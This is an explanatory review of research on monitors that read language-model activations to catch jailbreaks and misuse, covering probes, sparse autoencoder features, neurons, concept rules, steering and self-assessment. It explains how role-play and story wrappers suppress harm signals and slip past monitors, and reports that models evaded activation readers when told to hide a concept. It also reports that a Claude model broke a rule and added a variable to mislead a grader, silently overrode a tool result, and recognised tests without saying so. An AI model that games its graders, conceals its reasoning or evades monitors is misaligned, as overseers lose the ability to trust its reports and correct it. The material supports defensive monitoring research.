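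Monitors that read activations can also transfer better than monitors that read text. On Schwarz's pairs, text classifiers that counted words or strings of characters reached an AUROC of at most 0.567, well below the activation probes. Training on matched pairs raised the probes' AUROC to at least 0.980, but it also raised the text classifiers' to about 0.955. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, probes caught more attacks hidden in documents or tool results than several text-based monitors did at the same false-positive rate. This fits the production results for Claude, where a probe and a text classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

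The model's judgment may be easier to read when a prompt asks for it. Wang and colleagues found that chat models classified requests with 96.5 to 100% accuracy when asked directly, even on collections where the probes failed. The monitor in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction to classify the input, reads the activations without having the model write out an answer, and removes the instruction before the model replies.

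Asking the model whether the input was malicious raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 percentage points on attack collections absent from training. Probes that combined many tokens, which Mishra and colleagues didn't test, usually improved too. Asking for meaningless labels, A or B, raised AUROC about as much. The gain may therefore come from getting the model to classify the input at all, so it doesn't show that the probe reads a true judgment of harm.

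Training examples can also make a monitor rely less on wording to detect harm. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness, which raised its recall on indirect harmful requests that the model had answered from 24% to 98%. But it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, though recall fell to 89%. Karne didn't retrain the activation probes, so it is uncertain whether they would improve as much.

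Evidence from a related task suggests that they could. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test. When they added the same conversations without the attack, and harmless text formatted like an attack, to the probe's training data, false alarms on the harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16% in familiar applications.

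With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before retraining. This measure of recall matters most because it excludes attacks the agent resisted. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

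## Watching many features instead of one

If story or role-play features turn down the features that a monitor reads, the monitor could read the story and role-play features too. Swain and Dutta's measurements of suppression suggest that suitable candidates exist. An alarm on a suppressing feature would work only if the SAE's dictionary contains that feature, the operator knows what it does, and harmless conversations rarely activate it.

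### Suppressors in harmless conversations

Rarity is the hardest condition to meet. Take the earlier service with 1,000,000 conversations, of which 200 are successful jailbreaks. Suppose that half the jailbreaks use a story, and that a fiction feature is active in all of those and in 5% of the harmless conversations. An alarm on this feature flags 100 jailbreaks and 49,990 harmless conversations, so about one flagged conversation in 500 is a jailbreak. In general,

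jailbreaks flagged / harmless flagged = (p₁ / p₀) × (200 / 999,800)

where p₁ is the share of jailbreaks that activate the feature and p₀ is the share of harmless conversations that do. For half the alarms to be correct, the feature would have to be about 5,000 times as common in jailbreaks as in harmless conversations. With p₀ at 5%, the ratio can't exceed 20, even if every jailbreak activates the feature. Requiring a stronger activation probably wouldn't help much, since a novelist's draft is at least as fictional as a short role-play wrapper.

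A narrower feature catches fewer jailbreaks, but a larger share of the conversations it flags can be jailbreaks. If it activates on 20% of jailbreaks and one in 10,000 harmless conversations, the alarm flags 40 jailbreaks and about 100 harmless conversations. A feature for text that tells the model to ignore its rules might come close to these rates, but it would miss jailbreaks that don't contain such text.

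In principle, a monitor could use a suppressor to correct another feature's reading rather than to trigger the alarm. In an earlier example, a story feature with a strength of 12 and an influence of −0.5 lowered a safety feature's input from 10 to 4. Given the story feature's strength and influence, the monitor can add the 6 back and compare 10 with its threshold. An ordinary love story would still get a low corrected reading, because its input was low before the suppression, but a harmless crime novel might get a high one. The correction would also require identifying all the strong suppressors.

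### What a label leaves out

Finding suppressors by their labels is unreliable because automated labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, whereas suppression depends on what the feature adds to the activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron (a single unit of the small network in each layer) in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this whether a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers only the text that activates it and omits the name.

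A feature labelled "dialogue" could likewise weaken safety features, and an operator couldn't tell this from its label. To find out, the operator has to calculate the feature's influence on the safety features, as Swain and Dutta did, or change its strength and measure how the safety features change.

### Google DeepMind's test of SAE features

Even without looking for suppressors, a monitor might do better with a few well-chosen features than with one direction through the whole activation. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for detecting harmful intent. They expected probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that can use only a few features has less room to pick up accidental differences in the training data and so should rely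 on the concepts that matter.

The test used layer 20 of the chat model Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts from other collections. The harmful training prompts used four jailbreaks, including role-plays and a suffix found by a machine. Two other jailbreaks, including an "evil confidant" persona, appeared only in the unfamiliar set. A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied, so the probes had to detect the harmful request rather than predict a refusal.

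The researchers also wrote harmless prompts that contained alarming text. Some only asked how many words the text contained, while others placed it in a numbered list and told the model to ignore that item. In the unfamiliar set, the prompts asked for the text in capital letters or for synonyms of its key words. These examples penalise a probe that reacts to dangerous words alone.

The dense probe, which reads the whole activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single SAE feature were much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to help most. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

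The dense probe's score is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. The researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests and different instructions to harmless prompts, so a probe could learn to treat elaborate role-play as a sign of harm. Such a probe would recognise the unfamiliar persona, but it would also flag harmless role-play. The SAE may also have contributed to the dense probe's success. When the researchers inspected the SAE's features, they noticed that a question-mark feature separated the two classes well because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before the main comparison, so the dense probe could not learn them.

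### Why the features fell short

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to represent it. Or it may be simple, but the SAE learned the component concepts badly or lacks some of them. The SAE may also represent accidental differences between the collections just as well as it represents harm. Limiting a probe to a few features would then not make it favor the ones that represent harm.

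It is also possible that the SAE found the units the model computes with, and that these don't match what people mean by harm. The result would then be weaker evidence against using SAEs to study models, but this would make no difference to an operator choosing a monitor.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. The second criticism doesn't apply well to the DeepMind test, which changed both the prompts and the jailbreaks between training and testing. But its labels were clean, and a dense probe scored nearly perfectly, so SAEs could hardly have scored higher. A harder test, such as one with harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, could produce a different ranking.

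Other comparisons give little reason to expect a reversal. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes in difficult conditions and found that SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets, but combining the two kinds didn't consistently beat combining ordinary probes alone. According to Smith and colleagues, that study found that SAEs helped only when many labels were wrong, and perhaps when there was little training data.

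Anthropic had earlier reported a more favourable result for bioweapons classifiers in its Transformer Circuits Thread. It found that SAE features did better than raw activations in a few scenarios, but that raw activations were a strong baseline and features added considerable complexity. Smith and colleagues attribute the advantage to taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. They didn't find this especially useful for detecting harmful intent, perhaps because the model had already combined the evidence at the token that ends the user's turn.

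### Activity outside the dictionary

A feature monitor can't read the error term ε(x), the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. The model's later layers can. If a later feature reads the activation with a vector e, its input is

e · x = e · b + f₁(x)(e · d₁) + … + fₘ(x)(e · dₘ) + e · ε(x)

If the last term is −6, a safety feature loses 6 units of input, and no feature in the dictionary accounts for the loss. An operator watching every feature would see the safety feature weaken but would see no feature suppressing it.

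To measure how much useful information an SAE loses, Smith and colleagues trained one dense probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. Both probes could use any number of directions, so a limit on the number of features can't explain a difference between their results.

| SAE | Score lost on familiar test prompts | Score lost on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
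| Trained further on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the measure used for the dense probe, the original SAE lowers AUROC on unfamiliar prompts from about 0.999 to 0.951. A random harmful prompt then scores below a random harmless one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, so a developer who tests a feature monitor only on known attacks is unlikely to notice what the dictionary lacks.

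This shows that the error term contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. Separate evidence indicates that models do use what SAEs leave out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The model then typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate applies to the best SAEs of 2024, relies on extrapolated scaling curves and concerns prediction in general. Chen and Lindsey's finding is closer to jailbreaks. In one disguised prompt, error terms supplied much of the input to Claude's harmful-request features and strengthened the safety response. Error terms could also hide suppression of that response, but neither result demonstrates a jailbreak that works through them.

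A dense probe reads the whole activation, including ε(x), so it doesn't have this gap. A different weakness is that it collapses everything into one number.

### Single neurons as detectors

A monitor can track many components without a trained dictionary by reading neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, and these contributions make up the entire output of the layer's small network, so a full list of neurons includes any suppressor in this part of the model. But the layer's attention step also writes to the model's activations, and a wrapper that draws attention away from the request can weaken refusal without any suppressing neuron.

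A neuron monitor also has to treat strong negative activations as signals. SAE features never have negative activations, but many neurons can. A negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's vector, which is how the "John" neuron has its effect.

Neurons may be better detectors than researchers used to think. Many respond to unrelated kinds of text, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A second model used each description to distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. A description such as "violent threats" separates threats from recipes, but a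 monitor has to separate them from crime fiction and news reports.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tests neurons as harm detectors. For each concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons without labelled examples, based on the text that activates them and what they add to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

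Neurons could therefore help an operator who has just learned of a new kind of misuse and has no examples yet. Once examples exist, a trained classifier is usually better. The study concerns harmful text in general, so it doesn't show how well the neurons would detect a request inside a wrapper.

A monitor would also have many neurons to watch. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the specialised parts of their model with only a modest loss of accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in prediction error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36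 times as many neurons.

These are the neurons needed to predict text of every kind, and far fewer may affect refusal. But the trend is consistent with Swain and Dutta's suggestion that better-trained models spread refusal over more features. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from breaking models down completely into components. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) prioritizes work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations.

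### Rules over several concepts

A feature that is too common to trigger an alarm by itself may still be useful in combination with others. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, describe a monitor that applies written rules to combinations of concepts. One rule for phishing, messages that trick people into giving up information or access, is

refuse if creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking for access OR asking for personal information)

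Each of these concepts is common in harmless conversations, so no single one could trigger the alarm. An operator can change the rule without retraining anything, and can see from the matched concepts why the alarm went off.

GAVEL detects concepts with a trained classifier rather than an SAE or individual neurons. For each concept, the researchers collect hundreds of short texts, such as threats. They ask the model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and record its activations as it writes. In their tests, average recall was 95.5% using the output of the attention steps, compared with 82.3% using the output of the small networks.

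The classifier then estimates the probability that each concept is present at every new token. Each of its training examples contains only one concept, but it also detects concepts that overlap. In 54% of the malicious conversations it detected, some tokens had several active concepts. A rule usually applies to all the concepts found so far in the conversation, so a harmful combination can build up over several replies.

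That long memory can also link unrelated concepts. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem and then for help with a forgotten password, and the model tells the user to click a reset link. The conversation now contains content creation and an instruction to click, which satisfies the phishing rule. A shorter window would avoid this false alarm but could miss a scheme that develops slowly.

Rozenfeld and colleagues report that rules improve precision, the share of alarms that are correct. But rules don't solve the problem of suppressors, because an alarm that requires both a harm concept and a fiction concept can't catch more jailbreaks than the harm concept alone at the same threshold. Adding the fiction concept helps catch more jailbreaks only if the operator uses the reduction in false alarms to lower the harm threshold.

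For example, suppose a sensitive harm threshold flags 2% of harmless conversations, and 5% of harmless conversations involve fiction. If the two are independent, the rule flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, or about 1,000 in a million. But they're unlikely to be independent, since a lot of fiction involves crime. If one harmless story in ten exceeds the harm threshold, the rule flags 0.5%, or about 5,000 in a million.

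A rule can also require that a concept be absent. An operator with trained detectors for harm and refusal could flag activations that show harm without refusal, one of the unusual combinations that an anomaly detector is meant to catch. Exempting fiction to avoid flagging novelists would be riskier, because the exemption would also cover jailbreaks framed as stories.

Every rule depends on a vocabulary people chose in advance. GAVEL avoids the gaps in an SAE's dictionary, but it still can't detect a suppressor that nobody thought to include. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) described GAVEL as still a research project.

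### Comparing a request with and without its wrapper

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, found a way to identify the features that wrappers change without relying on labels. Their method, CC-Delta, runs the same harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a wrapper. It then compares the SAE features on the tokens of the request itself, which are identical in the two prompts. For feature f, the difference is

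d_f = (average strength on the plain request) − (average strength on the same tokens in the wrapper)

Suppose a feature has strengths of 4, 6 and 5 on three tokens of the plain request, and 1, 2 and 0 on the same tokens in the wrapper. The averages are 5 and 1, so d_f = 4 and the wrapper has weakened the feature. A feature whose average rises from 0 to 3 has d_f = −3. Positive differences point to suppressed features. Negative ones point to possible suppressors, but a feature can grow stronger in a wrapper without suppressing anything, and the method doesn't test whether it does.

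The researchers calculated the differences for 2,020 pairs of prompts, made from 404 harmful requests and five wrappers. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the general style of the prompts. They then tested whether each remaining feature's typical difference was zero, correcting for the tens of thousands of features tested. They ranked the features whose differences were statistically significant by the size of the median difference relative to its spread.

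The differences that CC-Delta measures capture only what a wrapper puts before the request, because text after a request doesn't change the activations on it. The framing suffixes that Yeo and colleagues studied would therefore produce no difference, even though they sharply weakened refusal features at later tokens.

### From an explanation to a defence

CC-Delta uses the differences to steer the model, not to raise an alarm. It encodes an activation x with the SAE, moves the chosen features towards their values on plain requests, converts the result back and adds the error ε(x). Let Δ_f be the average of d_f over all pairs, and α the strength of the steering. Everything except the change cancels, which leaves

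x′ = x + α · (sum of Δ_f times the direction of f, over the chosen features)

Because the sum is the same for every prompt, a developer can calculate it once and then add it as a fixed vector without running the SAE again. This also means the steering leaves ε(x) unchanged.

Assogba and colleagues tested the method on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using thirteen attacks. One was an adaptive version of PAIR, and seven of the other twelve were not in the training data. The method couldn't have learned directly from six of those seven, because they rewrite the request and the method needs the original words to appear in the wrapper.

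CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than contrastive activation addition, which steers with an average difference of whole activations. This was true on all four models, including on unfamiliar attacks. CC-Delta also preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Good protection often needed tens to hundreds of features, which again suggests that watching one or two wouldn't be enough. Latent adversarial training, which retrains the model, reached higher safety on three of the four models, but its balance between safety and usefulness can't be adjusted afterwards.

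This success is compatible with DeepMind's negative result because steering and detection are different tasks. A monitor has to tell prompts apart, whereas CC-Delta adds the same vector to all of them and the model's later layers determine which ones it refuses. The vector may push a jailbreak just far enough for the model to refuse it while leaving an ordinary question well short of that point. The chosen features can therefore steer the model well even if they don't detect jailbreaks well. Shone and Dunlap's neurons similarly steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harm less well than trained classifiers.

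Steering can also cause something like false alarms. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a shift that restored refusal in role-play jailbreaks also made models refuse many matched harmless requests. CC-Delta's usefulness score covers knowledge, instruction following and fluency, but not refusals of harmless role-play. Stronger protection with CC-Delta came with worse instruction following, so some of the chosen features may concern following instructions in general.

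### Why a live monitor can't make the comparison

A live monitor receives only the wrapped prompt, with no plain version to compare it with, and a rewritten request doesn't contain the original words. A second language model could try to extract the request, but the system would then need that model as well as an extra run of the guarded one. If the extraction worked, the operator could just check whether the guarded model refuses the plain request, and comparing features would add little.

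An operator could instead learn the features from pairs in advance and watch for them in live prompts. But every pair in CC-Delta contains a harmful request, so features that respond to the wrapper, whatever it contains, can pass the selection. An alarm on those features would flag harmless role-play. Discarding features that change in more than 95% of pairs doesn't prevent this, because a feature specific to one of the five wrappers changes in only about 20% of them.

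A control group of harmless requests in the same wrappers would help. For each feature, researchers could calculate

(difference for harmful requests) − (difference for harmless requests)

If a role-play feature rises by 3 in both groups, the difference is zero and the feature drops out. A feature that weakens by 4 only when the request is harmful stays in and would be a better candidate for an alarm. But the alarm would have to rely on a low reading, which also occurs in any conversation unrelated to harm.

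### Different attacks, different features

A list of features learned from known jailbreaks may not cover new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed on each of five chat models. The "features" in the title are the patterns these probes picked up, not SAE features.

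When the training data included every attack method, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The results held for linear and non-linear probes. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

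Scores below chance suggest a slightly different explanation, that probes may be recognising the attack method. If most successful examples in the training data come from a few methods, a probe can do well this way, but it then gives the wrong answer whenever a new method resembles one that usually fails. Ministral-8B was the exception, with better accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers point out that it lacks safety training, but it was also the easiest model to jailbreak, with a median success rate of 26% per method compared with 2 to 10% for the others. Its probes therefore had more successful examples to learn from.

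Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred poorly, whereas the DeepMind probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The DeepMind probe had to recognise a harmful request, which every jailbreak contains, while Kirch and colleagues' probes had to predict whether the model would answer one, which depends on how each attack works. An operator who wants to catch new jailbreaks is therefore better off looking for harmful requests than for the mechanism that makes each attack succeed.

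Different jailbreaks do seem to share some of their mechanism. CC-Delta learned from five wrappers and still helped against rewritten requests, and Ball and colleagues stopped many kinds of jailbreak by subtracting a vector taken from another kind. These results show that the same change to a model's activations can work against different attacks, but they don't guarantee that a monitor could recognise those attacks by the same activation pattern.

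If an operator builds a separate alarm for each mechanism, the false alarms add up. With 35 independent alarms, one per attack method, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 3.4% of harmless conversations would set off at least one. To keep the total at 0.1%, each alarm could flag only about 0.003% of harmless conversations. That would require higher thresholds, so each alarm would miss more of the attacks it was built to catch.

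## Translating activations into words

A monitor built from SAE features, neurons or written rules can detect only the concepts they cover. Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary words, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. A description could mention a disguised request or a strange role-play that no operator had thought to watch for.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool of this kind from Anthropic. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewrites an activation in a more readable form and then rebuilds the activation from it. The readable form is a short text instead of a list of features. Training repeats four steps:

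1. Take an activation h from one layer of the target model and scale it to length 1. For most of the Claude tests, the layer was two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert h, in place of one token, into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It turns the text into a vector ĥ.
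4. Calculate the error |h − ĥ|² and adjust both models to reduce it.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs words, which can't change by small amounts. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

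The researchers score an NLA by the share of variance it explains:

share explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. An NLA that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

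The error can be low even if the text is unreadable or false, as long as the reconstructor can decode it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 before starting reinforcement learning, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. They later checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

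The unexplained 20 to 40% of the variance can include the harmfulness signal that a jailbreak has weakened. If that signal accounts for 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out of the description lowers the score by about 0.005, so training does little to make the verbalizer mention it. If a wrapper has removed the signal from the activation, even an accurate description will omit it. The description may still mention the story or persona that suppressed the signal, but that alone doesn't distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless story.

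### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs much less computation. It comes from Anthropic's research on what Anthropic calls a global workspace, a set of concepts inside Claude that don't appear in its output. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, the slopes show how much a small change in each number of an activation would change the model's later tendency to produce each token. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and applies the average J̄ to a new activation x:

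token scores = J̄ x

The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe the activation. If "bomb" ranks near the top while the model is solving a spelling puzzle, the concept is probably present even though the word isn't in the text.

The original lens gives every position equal weight, so a few noisy ones can distort the average. For example, if nine positions give a slope of 1 for one entry in the table and a tenth gives −19, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*. The new lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The new lens also calculates the slopes differently and filters out tokens that appear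 for no good reason.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens was better at revealing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They present this as an early result, and it doesn't concern jailbreaks.

The lens is still a single linear map at each layer, so each token's score works like a linear probe. The lens provides one for every token in the vocabulary, and nobody has to collect labelled examples. But an operator who reads only the top ten tokens will miss a concept ranked twentieth, and no single token represents an idea such as "a harmless-looking part of a larger harmful task".

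### What the tools found in Claude

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it, often with no plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language.

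In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and attribution graphs supported this.

In a more worrying example from training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. Its written output contained no reason for this, but the descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

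The most systematic test examined whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies. They counted the model as aware in that transcript if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The technology site Noqta gives rates of about 16% on a destructive-coding test and under 1% on real Claude.ai conversations.

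Nobody can directly observe what a model represents, so the researchers changed it and checked whether the measure changed too. Steering the activations towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

One result shows how such a reader can miss a brief signal. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions mentioned one. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand, and even tokens next to the written remark often gave no sign of it. Suppose 1% of a reply's tokens carry a signal. A random sample of 50 then misses all of them with probability

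0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

An operator doesn't have to choose features for an NLA but still has to choose which layer it reads, and that choice affects the results. The researchers had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its scoring system. With an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint, the agent could trace the behaviour to its cause without seeing the training data. When the NLA read a layer two thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned individual flaws but not the cause. According to Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for other methods.

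### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

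Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also tended to increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, and there is nothing comparable to check claims about the model's intentions against.

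The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether they correspond to something the model uses. Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". In the description of an earlier token, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description therefore captured part of the model's plan.

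Invented details would cause false alarms in a jailbreak monitor. For example, a description of a model's activations on a crime novel might add a real victim or a request for instructions. If any mention of harm triggered an alarm, these errors would add up over many tokens. Requiring the same claim at several neighbouring tokens would reduce false alarms, but it would also make it harder to catch a brief signal, like the one in the spelling puzzle that hid the word "bomb".

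### From audits to monitoring

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test whether NLAs detect jailbreaks. Their data included traffic that other systems had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, but they used it only as a comparison group in studying evaluation awareness. A useful test would place harmful and harmless requests in the same wrappers, keep the harmful ones that the model answered, and measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

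The compute required would also limit such a monitor. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation would mean generating about 500,000 tokens with a model as large as the target. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. An operator could describe only a few positions, or only conversations that a probe has already flagged, but the second option would leave out the jailbreaks that the probe misses.

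In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that models told not to think about a neutral concept, such as bread, often evaded detection by linear probes, NLAs and the Jacobian lens.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

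### Asking the model instead

Asking the model is a simpler way to get a description in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA for finding out what a model represented at a given moment. A follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. But drawing new conclusions is an advantage when detecting misuse. If a request was spread over several messages, an operator wants the model to put the pieces together, even if it hadn't done so when it replied.

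Anthropic's self-assessment system, in which Claude judges each conversation after replying, takes this approach. As Zhang and colleagues describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, the verdict also includes the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and what led to the assessment. The system's recall on Claude Fable 5, measured against a stronger classifier at a 1% false-positive rate, was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations.

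These figures don't measure how many successful jailbreaks the system catches, because the flagged conversations can include requests that Claude refused. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, and Claude refused the request in 60 of them. If self-assessment flags all 60 and 18 of the other 40, its overall rate is 78%, but it catches only 45% of the 40 that Claude answered.

The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports a test of four model sizes in which self-assessment caught about 16% of violations with the smallest model and 96% with the largest, at the same false-positive rate. It also reports that removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data barely lowered recall on those kinds of misuse. Self-assessment therefore seems to share the main advantage of NLAs, the ability to notice harms nobody listed. It also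 takes far less computation, adding under 2%. But Claude learned to make these assessments from verdicts by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have picked up that model's blind spots.

### Can a jailbroken model report on itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that the model judging the conversation is the one the jailbreak has just persuaded to comply, and the jailbreak's role or story is still in its context. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the jailbreak was not built to work on it. If a persona weakens the model's harmfulness signal, it could also weaken that signal during the assessment.

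There are also reasons to expect the assessment to work. Judging a request is a different task from answering it, and a model can recognise harm in a request that it still answers. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* describes frontier models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning that their judgments of a request and their responses to it don't always match. It also found that models detected misuse fairly well when given a basic prompt asking for a judgment. By the time of the assessment, the conversation also contains the harmful answer, so the model no longer has to infer the meaning from a disguised prompt. *HARC* found harm signals in replies to disguised requests, which also suggests that the assessment could work.

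The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's test of self-assessment as a live block, which lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to ifeng. About two thirds of the successful attacks would therefore still have worked, partly because attackers can see which attempts were blocked, adjust and try again. The test doesn't separate this effect from the jailbreak's effect on the model's judgment, but it does show that attackers can often get the same model to both give a harmful answer and report nothing wrong.

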